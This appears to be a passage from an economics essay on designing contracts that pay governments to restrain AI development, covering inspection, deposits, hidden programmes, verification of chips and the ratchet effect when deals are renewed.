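In principle, a large enough deposit would allow the payer to make very few inspections. But the state would have to trust the payer with a large sum, which the payer could keep by declaring that a capable state had failed. The payer gains 20 − (10 + 2*a*) if it honours the contract, and keeps the deposit but gets no restraint if it cheats. A payer that runs its own inspections therefore has a reason to stay honest only if the deposit is at most 10 − 2*a*. In this example, the largest deposit that meets this condition without requiring more inspection than is needed to deter bluffing is 9, with *a* at 0.5. The deposit could be larger if an independent inspector trusted by both sides ran the inspections.

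If inspectors wrongly fail one capable state in ten, the payer's gain with a deposit of 8 falls from 3.2 to about 2.9, even if the payer keeps the forfeited deposits. The gain falls mainly because a tenth of the payer's best deals fall through. A risk-averse government would ask for more money to accept the chance of being wrongly failed.

Rewards can serve the same purpose as deposits. Townsend shows that checking reports at random can work better than a fixed rule about which ones to check. In 1989, the economists Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png found that, under very general conditions, a tax authority should audit some returns at random and reward the taxpayers it finds were honest. Suppose the payer perfectly inspects half of the states that claim to be capable. It could pay 20 to a state that passes inspection and only 2 to one that it doesn't inspect. A capable state would get 11 on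 average, which just covers its programme and its expected loss of secrets. A bluffer would gain nothing, and the payer would gain 3.25 without holding any deposit. But a capable state that wasn't inspected would have to give up a programme worth 10 for a payment of 2. It would probably back out unless the payer had some other hold over it.

It matters whether inspection comes before or after payment. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025) contrasts audits before an award, when the principal can simply withhold it, with audits afterwards, when the principal can impose only a limited punishment. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) studies the second case, with several candidates competing for a prize. When there are many candidates, the principal draws the winner at random from a shortlist of everyone above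 a threshold and some of those below it, because it can't just pick the highest claim. A payer can expect to recover little of what it has already paid a government, so it should finish the capability check before it pays anything substantial.

### Signals the state does not control

After signing the contract, the payer may also learn something without sending inspectors, for instance from trade statistics or satellite pictures. Riordan and Sappington (1988) show in *Optimal contracts with public ex post information* that a buyer can sometimes use such a signal to do as well as if it had known the seller's costs from the start, if the signal is public and correlated with those costs and the seller is indifferent to risk.

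Suppose, for example, that trade statistics show large purchases of AI chips with probability 0.8 if the state is capable and 0.3 if it is weak. The high-pay contract could pay the state 13.2 if the statistics show large purchases and charge it 2.8 if they don't. A capable state then gets 0.8 × 13.2 − 0.2 × 2.8 = 10 on average, which equals its reservation value. A weak state that bluffs gets 0.3 × 13.2 − 0.7 × 2.8 = 2 on average, which only covers what it gives up. Neither type of state earns a rent, and the payer gains the full 3.7.

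These figures follow from Riordan and Sappington's formulas, as restated in Danau and Vinella's *On the optimal use of correlated information in contractual design under limited liability* (2016). The gap between the two payments is the rent to be removed, here 8, divided by the difference between the two probabilities, here 0.5. A less informative signal therefore requires a much larger gap. If the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.5, the contract would have to pay 42 after a good reading and charge 38 after a bad one.

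Danau and Vinella also describe closely related work by Crémer and McLean on auctions, in which other bidders' reports serve as the signal. A payer dealing with several states could try this if the states' capabilities were correlated, for example because the states depended on the same chip supplier, as long as they didn't coordinate their reports.

The weak point is the charge of 38 after a bad reading, because no court can make a government pay it on the basis of a trade statistic. *Contractual Design with Correlated Information under Limited Liability* (Demougin and Garvie, 1991) shows that once limits on an agent's losses bind, the agent keeps some rent and the principal can't reach the full-information outcome. In the example with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3, if the payer can withhold payment but can't charge the state, it would pay 12.5 after a good reading and nothing after a bad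 one. A bluff would then yield 1.75, compared with 8 without the signal, and the payer would gain about 2.5.

Even this assumes that a capable state will give up its programme without payment when it is unlucky. If such a state can take its programme back, the payer loses one capable state in five and gains only about 1.4, which is still twice its gain from the best single price.

A government's best signal may be secret intelligence that it can't show to anyone. Gonzalez-Morin and Martimort (2026), in *On The (Relative) Merits of Money Burning For Optimal Contracting*, point out that a buyer with a private signal will report whatever lowers its bill. The contract therefore has to leave the buyer equally well off whatever it reports. One way is to destroy part of the payment when the signal contradicts the seller. This could remove the seller's rent completely, but it is usually too wasteful,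 and varying the quantity along with the price is generally better. For AI restraint, the payer would pay more when its intelligence confirmed the state's claim, and the state would give up more of its programme in return. That can't work if the state has to dismantle the programme before the intelligence arrives, which makes destroying money more attractive.

### Evidence and burden

In the running example, inspection has two opposing effects on the incentive to bluff. In the expression (1 − *a*)(8 + 2*a*), the first bracket falls as *a* rises because a bluff is more likely to fail. The second bracket rises because the payer has to compensate capable states for the secrets they lose. This compensation makes bluffing more attractive, since a successful bluffer collects it without having lost any secrets.

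An unpleasant inspection that detects nothing can deter capable states rather than weak ones making frivolous claims, because capable states have more to expose. Suppose the inspection imposes a burden worth 2 on a capable state and none on a weak one. The payer must then raise the high payment to 12, a bluff yields 10, and the payer's average loss rises from 1.9 to 3.9.

Yang (2022), in *Costly Multidimensional Screening*, proves more generally that the principal should impose no burden when the people who most want the deal also tend to bear the burden most easily. In one example, borrowed from Joseph Stiglitz, a health insurer moves its office to the fifth floor of a building without a lift. This can help the insurer, because the people most likely to fall ill want insurance most and also find the stairs hardest. Making customers queue could backfire if those same people are more often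 out of work and so don't mind waiting. Yang's result applies to the payer because a weak state, which gives up little, is keenest to sell its restraint and also has the fewest secrets to protect from inspectors.

The result also requires that, for the payer, if more restraint by a capable state is worth more than it costs, so is more restraint by a weak state. This condition holds in the running example, where both bargains are worth making. It fails if a weak state's restraint is worth nothing to the payer, and a burden can then help in an odd way.

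Suppose the state is equally likely to be capable or weak, and the payer would only break even by paying 10 whichever type it is. The payer could instead let the state choose between 10 for full restraint with no inspection and 8 for opening all its AI laboratories to inspection with no restraint. If opening them would cost a capable state at least 8 and a weak state nothing, the weak state takes the 8 and the payer gains 1 on average. But the payer would then be giving money to a government that had done nothing for it, which would be hard to defend at home.

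A burden could also help if weak states found it *harder* to bear, just as the insurer's riskier customers find the stairs harder to climb. Rerunning part of a past training run in front of inspectors might be such a burden. A state that trained the model still has the data and the code, whereas a state that didn't would have to build most of a programme to pass.

### When monitoring reveals too much

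The example also assumed that lost secrets have a price and that the payer can refund it. With a perfect check, the payer could refund up to 9. Above that, it would do better to leave capable states out. Governments may refuse to sell some secrets at any price, especially to the state most able to use them.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, one state may secretly arm and another wants it not to. The second state can offer a better settlement in exchange for restraint, or it can attack or build up its own forces. It has some chance of detecting secret arming on its own, and a better chance if the first state opens up to monitoring. But opening up may also show the second state how to win a war or an arms race. A deal therefore has to meet two requirements:

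- *Transparency*: monitoring must be good enough that secret arming isn't worth the risk.
- *Security*: monitoring must not reveal so much that the other side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal.

Some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, if monitoring revealed nothing of military use beyond whether a state was complying. When monitoring reveals too much, no level of openness can both expose cheating and protect the inspected state's military secrets. A refund doesn't solve this, because the state paying it could still use the secrets and can't credibly promise not to.

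Coe and Vaynman test the model on three sets of negotiations, including those with Iraq. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Most of the obstruction concerned Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both concealing weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. The United States was trying to have Saddam overthrown at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had something to hide.

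Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They reached no such deal on armies or air forces. Civilian aircraft and factories could quickly be switched to military use, and only inspections would have given enough assurance. Britain opposed such inspections partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material were. If France had learned this, it might have stopped trusting Britain's promise to defend it.

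The third set comes from the Cold War. In talks on intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they couldn't accept the proposal either. In the second round, which led to the INF Treaty of 1987, they suggested inspecting a single production facility, using a sensor that could tell whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the designs of permitted missiles. The Soviet leadership concluded that inspections would embarrass its military more than they would weaken it.

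The Iraqi case is a reason not to treat a refusal as an admission of weakness. A state that turns down the demanding check may be weak, or it may be capable but have more to protect than the payer is offering to refund. Britain's case is in some ways better for the payer, because it suggests that weakness can itself be a valuable secret. A weak state that allies or rivals believe to be strong might be reluctant to risk failing a check, which would make bluffing less attractive. The running example leaves out this effect.

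The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) compares 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and by how widely armed forces and the economy use them. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and they see more that is unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used. Technologies with both problems, such as drones and cyber weapons, fall into what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone", where almost no agreements exist. Nuclear technology has only the first problem, and states have accepted intrusive nuclear inspections because these reveal relatively little about anything else.

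AI software as a whole probably falls in the dead zone. Large collections of specialised chips are easier to tell apart from ordinary computing and are kept in fewer places, so an agreement about them might be more likely to succeed.

### What inspectors could find out about an AI programme

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys what governments could check about one another's AI work. The simplest method is to visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that they stay there. Given access, inspectors could start immediately. They could also verify a chip's location remotely by measuring how quickly it responds to servers around the world, but only if nobody can extract the secret key that identifies it.

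Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. A data centre could keep a log of its work, and inspectors could rerun parts of that work in another data centre that both sides trust. To allow tests of a finished model, the state could run it in a protected area of a chip that accepts only code both sides have approved, so the tester would see the results without obtaining the model. In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected most of the methods they discussed to need years of development, though they thought physical access could often substitute for missing technology.

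A capability check looks for the opposite lie from a compliance inspection. A state that breaks an agreement wants to understate its capability, so inspectors have to worry about undeclared chips and training spread over many small sites. Hidden chips don't help a state that is bluffing, because it wants to appear more capable than it is. The state also has to supply the proof, so inspectors needn't search the whole country. That should make a capability check less intrusive, at least in the number of sites opened to inspectors.

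A bluffer could also borrow chips for the week of the inspection, or present a model that someone else trained as its own. Records of where the chips have been over the past year would help expose borrowing. Rerunning parts of the claimed training run would help expose a model trained by someone else, because it is difficult to reproduce training that never took place. Tests of the finished model are weaker evidence of who made it. They may also be an unreliable measure of what it can do, since Scher and Thiergart describe the science of such evaluations as at an early stage.

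A full set of test results would also show the payer how close the state was to the frontier and where it was ahead, which is more detail than the payer needs to choose between two contracts. An evaluation that reported only whether the model had passed an agreed threshold would protect the state in much the same way as the missile sensor did.

Passing a capability check doesn't show whether the state will keep its promise afterwards. The check happens once, before payment, while compliance inspections have to continue for as long as the restraint does. Later inspectors can compare what they find with the list of chips compiled for the capability check, so a capable state that wanted to cheat would show just enough chips to pass and leave the rest off the list.

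Any capability check also gives states near the threshold a reason to buy chips and qualify, so the payer could encourage the build-up it wants to prevent. The payer could reduce this problem by counting only chips and models that a state can show it had before the offer became public.

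## Which state collects the information rent?

So far the weak state has collected all the rent, because it could gain by overstating its capability, and the capable state has received only its reservation value. But some capable states might prefer to look weak. A government could accept a small payment, shut down a small programme in front of inspectors and keep its real one running. If the capable state is the one tempted to lie, the payer has to give it a rent to reveal its capability.

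Aguirre and Beitia (2014), in *Countervailing Incentives in Adverse Selection Models*, give a general test for which states collect the rent. The test is whether a given contract, from the set the payer would offer if it knew every state's type, is worth more to a weak state or to a capable one. In the running example it is worth more to a weak state, so states are tempted to overstate their capability, and the weakest earn the most rent. If contracts were worth more to capable states, states would be tempted to understate their capability, and the most capable would earn the most.

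### A capable state that hides

Suppose the payer offers a weak state 2 for full restraint and inspects it only lightly, mostly at sites the state itself declares. A capable state could declare a small programme like a weak state's, close it and carry on elsewhere. If the decoy costs nothing, the state then has the payment of 2 and a programme worth 10. With probability *d* the payer finds the hidden programme, and the state loses both. On average, hiding yields

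12(1 − *d*).

When *d* is below 1/6, hiding yields more than the 10 that the state could get by openly refusing. At *d* = 0.1 hiding yields 10.8, so a capable state will come forward only if an honest contract leaves it with 10.8, which is a rent of 0.8.

Hiding also makes the simplest offer, 2 to every state, less valuable to the payer. When states couldn't hide, a capable state refused this offer, so the payer learned that the state was capable. If it can hide, it accepts the 2 and continues its programme in secret. If the payer never detects hidden programmes, its average gain from this offer falls from 0.7 to 0.1, and it wrongly believes that every state has stopped.

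The threshold of 1/6 assumes the payer can shut down any programme it finds. If a state caught hiding a programme loses only the payment, hiding yields 10 + 2(1 − *d*), which exceeds 10 unless detection is certain. At *d* = 0.1, the rent is then 1.8. A payer without some further threat, such as sanctions, would have to find practically every hidden programme or pay capable states extra.

### How each lie makes the other pay better

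The extra 0.8 for a capable state also goes to any weak state that bluffs successfully. Leaving aside refunds for lost secrets, the high payment rises from 10 to 10.8, and the gain from bluffing rises from 8 to 8.8. The payer might respond by paying weak states more to stay honest, but a capable state that hides its capability would collect that money too.

The demanding check in the earlier example exposes a bluff with probability *a*. If *a* is less than 1, the low payment must exceed 2, and the payer must then detect more hidden programmes to keep capable states honest.

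| Chance of exposing a bluff | Low payment | Chance of detection needed to deter hiding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 39% |
| 0.75 | 4.4 | 30% |
| 1 | 2 | 17% |

If detection falls short of these levels, raising either payment forces the payer to raise the other. Suppose the payer exposes half of all bluffs but finds only a tenth of hidden programmes. To keep both types honest, it would have to pay about 19.8 to a state that claims to be capable and 10.9 to one that claims to be weak. It would lose 5.6 on average, whereas it gained 0.1 with the same check and no hiding.

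Both contracts therefore need some inspection, and a thorough check on the high-paying one makes the low-paying one cheaper to police. With a perfect check on claims of capability, the low payment stays at 2, and hiding costs the payer only the rent of 0.8 it pays a capable state. That rent averages 0.24 and reduces the payer's gain from 2.8 to about 2.6. The payer could avoid the rent by raising *d* from 0.1 to 1/6. Only states that claim to be weak would need the extra inspection, and the chance of facing one is 0.7, so the improvement is worth buying if it costs less than about 0.34 per state inspected.

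### States that are pulled both ways

In the hiding example, weak and capable states are tempted to lie in opposite directions. A single state can also have reasons both to overstate and to understate its capability, which economists call *countervailing incentives*. The idea comes from work on outside options. Martimort and Stole (2022), in *Participation constraints in discontinuous adverse selection models*, note that the textbook treatment gives every type the same outside option, and credit Tracy Lewis and David Sappington with starting the study of outside options that differ by type in 1989.

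States' reservation values differ in the running example, but that alone gives a state no reason to understate its value. By signing, a state gives up exactly what it would have kept by refusing, so it is tempted only to exaggerate that amount. It would have a reason to understate it only if some other cost were higher for weak states. Lewis and Sappington studied a regulated firm with privately known marginal and fixed costs, where, as Aguirre and Beitia describe it, a higher marginal cost went with a lower fixed cost. The firm wanted to exaggerate both but couldn't, because claiming that one was high meant admitting that the other was low.

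Something similar could happen with AI restraint. Suppose every state that signs must set up a chip register and an inspection service. A capable state already has most of the people it needs, while a weak state has to start from nothing. Let reservation values *v* be spread evenly from 2 to 10, and let the set-up cost be 0.75 × (10 − *v*), which is 6 for the weakest state and nothing for the most capable. The payer covers the set-up cost and compensates the state for its lost programme. Claiming to be more capable therefore gets a state more for its programme but less help with setting up.

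The total cost to a state of giving up a share *s* is

*vs* + 0.75(10 − *v*) = 7.5 + *v*(*s* − 0.75).

States want to overstate their capability if the share is above 75%, because the cost then rises with capability, and to understate it if the share is below 75%, because the cost then falls. At 75% the cost is 7.5 for every state, so the payer can pay 7.5 and no state gains by lying.

Now let a share *s* of any state's restraint be worth 18*s* − 8*s*² to the payer. With full information, the payer would ask for everything from the weakest state, half from the most capable one, and 75% from a state with a value of 6. The best menu under private information looks like this:

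| Reservation value | Share given up | Rent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0.25 |
| 3 | 88% | 0.06 |
| 4 to 8 | 75% | 0 |
| 9 | 63% | 0.06 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.25 |

States at both ends of the range collect rent, while those in the middle half collect none. The payer pools the middle states because tailoring their shares would gain it little. A state with a value of 5 would ideally give up 81% instead of 75%, but the payer would then have to pay more rent to every weaker state, any of which could claim to have that value. If the payer required the full-information share from every state, the states at either end would each earn 0.5 instead of 0.25.

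Jullien (2000), in *Participation constraints in adverse selection models*, finds that types in the middle may also be left out altogether. That can happen here too. The payer gains 1.5 from each middle state and 1.75 from each state at either end. If every contract cost it another 1.6 to run, it would do best to sign only states with values below about 3.1 or above about 8.9.

Which states earn no rent depends on how the set-up cost varies with capability. In the example, the cost falls at a steady rate. If it instead falls slowly among weak states and steeply among capable ones, the middle states are still pooled, but only one type among them earns no rent, a result Aguirre and Beitia attribute to Lewis and Sappington. If the cost falls steeply at first and then levels off, the pattern can reverse, with middling states collecting the most rent and the weakest and most capable collecting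 none. A middling state then needs far less help than the weakest, so it could profitably pose as one of them, or as a capable state. Maggi and Rodriguez-Clare (1995), in *On Countervailing Incentives*, show that the best menu in such cases gives each type different terms, so pooling isn't inevitable when states have incentives to misreport in both directions.

It would be hard to tell which of these cases applies to real governments. The nearest application is probably a 2008 study by Glenn Sheriff of emission cuts in politically influential industries. Aguirre and Beitia report that firms in that setting can have incentives both to overstate and to understate their productivity if the more productive ones also give up more profit by cutting emissions. The example's assumption of smooth costs may also not fit AI, since a programme may be worth little until it can train a frontier model and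 a great deal afterwards. Martimort and Stole extend the method to payoffs that jump like this, for instance because of fixed costs or sunk investment.

### Hiding what exists and faking what does not

A state with 100,000 advanced chips can show an inspector only 10,000 of them, but it can't show more than it has unless it borrows some. Economists have long built this asymmetry into some models. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) cites a 1989 model by Tian in which people can understate what they own but not overstate it.

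Which state collects the rent therefore depends partly on what proof the payer demands. If the payer insists on seeing the chips and the model, a state will find it difficult to exaggerate its capability. But a state that wants to look weak can simply not disclose what it has, and the payer then has to find it.

A state's chances of hiding a programme depend on the programme's size. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that a facility with the computing power of 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, would be hard to conceal, though nobody could rule it out with full confidence. Of 20.2 million chips produced, 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them, and many of the rest probably can be too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. This is a loose limit on what could be hidden, because a million chips would be enough for ten facilities of that size.

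Electricity use is another clue. Scher and Thiergart put the demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, but the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate that much, so a state might power a hidden site without using the grid. They also report that the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, the same computing power would need only about 12 megawatts after five years, and by a 2023 estimate about 500 data centres already had a capacity above 10 megawatts. Spreading training over many small sites makes the search even harder, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out. Information from spies and whistleblowers may prove more useful than tracking either chips or power.

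But a hidden programme is also worth less than an open one. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could run 100,000 H100s' worth of chips underwater, but large training runs need so much hands-on maintenance that this would make sense only for a state that mainly wanted concealment. Underground sites would be much easier to maintain.

In the example, at *d* = 0.1, hiding stops being worthwhile if concealment reduces the programme's value by more than about 9%. Even with no chance of detection, a 20% loss is enough to deter it. These modest losses are enough because a hider can gain only the low payment of 2, whereas a successful bluffer gains 8. As long as the low payment stays small, hiding should therefore be cheaper to deter than bluffing. A government might still hide its programme for reasons unrelated to the payment, such as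 fear of sanctions, and the payer would then have to offer more.

### If states could only understate

Gan and Li (2026), in *Screening for Choice Sets*, work out the best offer to make to an agent who can hide options but can't invent them. In their model, the agent privately knows which options are feasible, such as business plans or policy reforms, and chooses which of them to show the principal. Once the agent discloses an option, the principal can verify it and knows what it would be worth to both sides. The options are *nested*, meaning that a more capable agent has every option a less capable one has, and more.

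An agent that hides some of its options gets what a less capable agent would get, because it can't use the options it hides. To get agents to disclose all their options, the principal therefore only has to ensure that an agent's payoff never falls as its disclosed capability rises. (The principal must also give every agent at least what that agent could get by disclosing nothing.) An ordinary screening menu has to do more, because a weak state that takes a capable state's contract gets a higher payoff from it than the capable state does.

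The main result depends on what each type would receive if the principal knew its type. If that payoff rises with capability, the principal can offer it and do as well as with full information. If it falls over some range, the best rule holds the payoff constant around that range and keeps the full-information payoff elsewhere. Gan and Li give the example of a chief executive who knows which business plans are feasible. A better plan succeeds more often, so the board can motivate the executive with a smaller bonus, which gives the executive a reason to hide the plan. The best rule promises the same expected pay for every plan above a certain quality. The board adds a fixed salary when the plan is excellent and approves middling plans only some of the time, even though both sides would gain from going ahead.

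If states fitted this model, the payer would gain the full 3.7 in the running example, pay no rent, and not need to know how likely each type was. This is because the payoff under full information rises with capability, from 2 for a weak state to 10 for a capable one.

States probably fit the assumption about faking best, as long as the payer checks for borrowed chips and models trained by someone else. Nesting is plausible if one state leads the other in everything, but less so if one has more chips and the other has better researchers. Inspectors can verify that a programme exists but not how much its government values it, so even with perfect inspection a state would keep some of the rent from overstating that value.

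The assumption that hidden options are useless is even less accurate for governments. A government can keep training an undeclared AI model without anyone's permission, whereas an executive needs the board's permission to carry out a plan. The 12(1 − *d*) comes from this undeclared training, and it would be 2 in the executive-and-board model.

Gan and Li also let the principal commit to punishing any agent that holds something back, by giving it the worst outcome the principal can impose with the options it already has. If a payer offers only money, the harshest punishment it can impose on a sovereign state is to withdraw the offer. A payer that could also impose chip controls has a stronger threat, but the same controls might make states afraid to disclose anything. Suppose the payer would normally tighten controls on any state that revealed an advanced programme, leaving that state worse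 off than a weak one. Under the rule that payoffs must not fall with capability, the payer would then have to promise in advance to treat states that come forward at least as well as weak ones.

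## What changes when the deal has to be renewed?

So far we have assumed that the payer and the state sign only one contract. In practice they would probably have to renew the deal every year or so, and by then the payer would have seen which terms the state chose. If that choice showed that the state was weak, the payer could offer it less next time. A state that expects this has a reason to hide its weakness from the start, which economists call the *ratchet effect*.

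### From factory targets to contracts

The idea comes from central planning. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, describes setting future targets from current performance as an almost universal feature of such planning. Suppose a factory manager earns a bonus of 1 for each unit above target, and planners raise the next target by 30% of any excess. An extra unit this year raises next year's target by 0.3, the following year's by 0.21, and so on. At an interest rate of 10%, the bonuses lost later are worth 0.75 today, so the extra unit earns the manager only 0.25 overall. Keren, Miller and Thornton, in *The Ratchet*, find that under the standard Soviet bonus scheme the ratchet usually, but not always, keeps output below capacity.

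Weitzman's manager knows in advance how the target will move. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) instead lets the planner choose whatever new terms look best each year. The firm has either high or low productivity. (The productive firm corresponds to the weak state, because both lose little by supplying what the other side wants.) A productive firm can hide its type by producing little, which gives up some profit this year but gets it easier terms next year. It reveals its type if the lost profit is larger than the discounted value of the easier terms, and hides it if the lost profit is small enough. In between, it hides its type some of the time, so the planner gets only partial information about its productivity.

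The planner can respond with a higher first-year bonus than it would pay in a one-off deal, because this often makes holding back more expensive. Sometimes the planner does best by setting first-year terms that only a productive firm will accept, even though it would want both types to produce in a one-off deal.

### A two-year version of the running example

Suppose now that one year of the programme is worth 10 to a capable state and 2 to a weak one, and that the payer buys full restraint one year at a time. There is no inspection, and neither side can commit in advance to a second-year deal. Both sides value a gain next year at 0.9 times the same gain today. If the payer knows the state's type by the second year, it offers exactly that type's reservation value.

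Suppose the payer offers capable states 10 in the first year. A weak state that bluffs gains 8 now and another 8 next year, worth 7.2 today, because the payer still believes it is capable. If it admits to being weak, it gets only 2 next year and gains nothing. The payer must therefore offer 10 + 8 × 0.9 = 17.2 now to get a weak state to admit it. But a capable state can also claim to be weak and take the 17.2. It gains 7.2 in the first year, then refuses the 2 it is offered in the second and restarts its programme, which economists call "take the money and run".

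Paying capable states more makes bluffing more attractive by the same amount, so it doesn't solve the problem. The weak state's payment must exceed the capable state's by at least 7.2 to prevent bluffing, but it can't be larger at all if the deal is also to prevent running.

The payer could instead ask the two types for different shares in the first year. If a capable state gives up *s* for *T* and a weak state gives up *s*′ for *T*′, the conditions are:

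- The weak state does not bluff: *T*′ − 2*s*′ ≥ *T* − 2*s* + 7.2.
- The capable state does not take the money and run: *T* − 10*s* ≥ *T*′ − 10*s*′.

Adding the inequalities gives 8(*s*′ − *s*) ≥ 7.2, so the weak state's share must exceed the capable state's by at least 0.9. A capable state can then give up at most a tenth of its programme in the first year. The cheapest separating offer requires a capable state to give up nothing that year and pays a weak state 9.2, but the payer still loses 1.0 on average over the two years.

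Laffont and Tirole (1985), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, prove the stronger result that no first-year scheme separates all the types of a regulated firm whose efficiency can lie anywhere in a range. A firm that imitates a slightly less efficient one loses almost nothing this year and earns a noticeable profit next year, because the regulator then sets terms suited to the less efficient firm. When the regulator is only slightly unsure about the firm's efficiency, its best scheme involves a lot of pooling.

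In the running example, adding a third type makes full separation impossible if the payer would buy full restraint from all three in the second year. The shares of each neighbouring pair of types would have to differ by 0.9, and two such gaps don't fit between 0 and 1. A longer deal has the same effect, because with two types and three years the gap would have to be 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, which is more than 1.

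*Dynamic Contracting with Limited Commitment and the Ratchet Effect* (Gerardi and Maestri, 2020) studies a relationship between a firm and a worker that has no fixed end. When both are very patient, the firm either offers everyone the same contract and never learns whether the worker is productive, or dismisses unproductive workers at the start. Which it does depends on how likely the worker is to be productive. For the payer, this would mean either paying every state as though it were capable or making no deal with the capable ones.

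When the chance that the state is capable was 0.3, the payer in the one-year example offered 2 and gave up on capable states. This is harder to sustain over two years, because the payer is tempted to raise its offer after a refusal, and some weak states hold out for the higher offer, as some states with nuclear programmes may have done. About 54% of weak states refuse, so a refusal leaves a 4/9 chance that the state is capable, which is just low enough for the payer to keep offering 2. The payer gains about 0.96 over the two years, compared with 1.33 if it could commit to offering 2 in both.

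When the chance that the state is capable starts above 4/9, the ratchet costs the payer nothing. The payer offers 10 to every state in both years, so no state reveals anything the payer could exploit.

### Inspection with a second year to come

Inspection changes this because a good enough check will expose a weak state. In the earlier menu with a demanding check, a weak state that passed as capable collected the high payment once. Now it also gains 7.2 from being treated as capable the next year. If the check exposes half of all bluffs, the payment needed to keep a weak state from bluffing rises from 6.5 to 10.1, and a capable state could make a small profit by taking that payment and then leaving the deal.

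A check that exposes at least 51% of bluffs avoids this. With a weaker check, the payer must also give capable states a premium for staying honest. That premium is about 15 if the check exposes only a quarter of bluffs. A perfect check removes the ratchet, and the payer doesn't have to repeat the check, so it gains 2.8 in the first year and the full 3.7 in the second. Renewal therefore strengthens the case for thorough inspection over weak inspection.

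### Do people actually hold back?

The ratchet effect is hard to find in real workplaces because nobody can see how much workers could have produced. In experiments, researchers can assign or measure people's ability.

Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999), in *Gaming against managers in incentive systems*, had Chinese students and Chinese managers play a game between firms and planners. Productive firms tended to produce less in the first period than would have maximized their payoff in a one-off game, to avoid a tougher target in the second. But players learned this only gradually, and by the end they still hadn't fully converged on the pooling outcome that theory predicts. Making the payoffs five times larger significantly increased strategic play at the start. Describing the game openly as one between planners and managers also made the managers, who had dealt with this situation in their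 jobs, more strategic, though it hardly affected the students.

*Testing for the Ratchet Effect* (Cardella and Depew, 2016) reports an experiment in which people at Texas Tech University did a real task for a piece rate over two periods. Some had a fixed rate, which showed how much people produced when they had no reason to hold back. Others faced a lower rate in the second period if they produced too much in the first, and they held back significantly. The paper also describes a field experiment by Bellemare and Shearer at a tree-planting firm, where workers planted less during a trial period if low output could earn them a higher rate later.

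The effect doesn't always appear. In a 1998 experiment by Chaudhuri, most players openly revealed their type, but the players setting the quotas rarely used this information against them. Abeler, Huffman and Raymond (2023) find in *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision* that a complicated pay scheme can hide how working hard now will hurt people later, so they work harder than they would if they fully understood the scheme.

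A payer probably can't count on governments being confused in this way. Governments have officials to study the terms, and much more at stake than laboratory subjects. They also decide in groups, and *Signaling in Deterministic and Stochastic Settings* (Jeitschko and Normann, 2011) cites experiments by Cooper and Kagel in which teams played far more strategically than individuals. The managers' behaviour also suggests that governments would be less confused, at least if they have experience of this kind of bargaining.

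### Promising to ignore what was learned

The payer's most direct remedy is to promise not to use this year's choice against the state next year. Laffont and Tirole show that a regulator able to keep such a promise should offer the same terms in both years. Any two-year plan is worth the same to each side as a one-year lottery between the two years' terms. In their model, the regulator does better by offering the average of those terms than by running the lottery, so it has no reason to vary them.

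In the running example, this means offering 2 in both years, whatever happens in the first. But after a refusal, the payer and a capable state would both gain by breaking the promise and agreeing on a price between 10 and 20. Even a court wouldn't help, since neither side would ask it to enforce the promise.

The same problem affects contracts for partial restraint. When a state lost little by giving up the first part of its programme, the best menu included a contract for about 35% restraint, meant for a capable state. A state that chooses this contract shows that it is capable, and the two sides could then share another 4.2 a year by moving to full restraint. But a weak state that expected this change would gain 8 in the second year by bluffing, compared with about 1 under the original terms.

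Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin give a similar example about insurance in *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information*. The insurer learns a firm's private information from how many people the firm employs in the first period. The contract prescribes inefficiently low employment in the next period, so both sides would then gain by changing it. But because they can foresee this change, the original terms no longer ensure that the firm's first choice is honest.

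Oliver Hart and Jean Tirole compared renting, selling and long leases in 1988. They found that a long lease the parties can revise by agreement leads to the same outcome as an outright sale by a seller who can't commit to future prices. Such a seller is tempted to improve the offer for anyone who has refused. The payer would face the same temptation if it bought two years of restraint at once, for example by paying a state to dismantle its programme. In the running example, the payer would still gain only 0.96.

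Changes of government weaken the promise further. One reason Laffont and Tirole give for assuming no commitment is that one administration cannot bind the next. They add that a regulator that expects to be replaced puts less weight on the future and so has less reason to pay for information its successor will use. Freixas and colleagues mention that planning several years ahead is expensive, partly because the plan has to allow for whatever the planner might learn in the meantime.

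### Remedies that rely less on promises

The payer could put some of the money in *escrow*, where a third party holds it and pays it to the state in the second year if the state is still complying. The payer would then pay a weak state 10 in each year, with 8 of the second payment coming from escrow, instead of 17.2 in the first year and 2 in the second. The two schedules are worth the same to a weak state that stays. A capable state that took the contract and left after a year would no longer make a profit, so the types could separate.

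Escrow doesn't reduce the rent, though. Every state still ends up with 10 a year, and the payer loses 3.6 on average over the two years, the same as if it had offered 10 to everyone. Escrow does protect the deal against a change of government on the payer's side, because the new government can't easily take the money back. The recipient state won't agree to give the money up, so the promise is also safe from renegotiation. Escrow protects less well against a change of government in the recipient state, where the new government may value AI more than the money still in the account.

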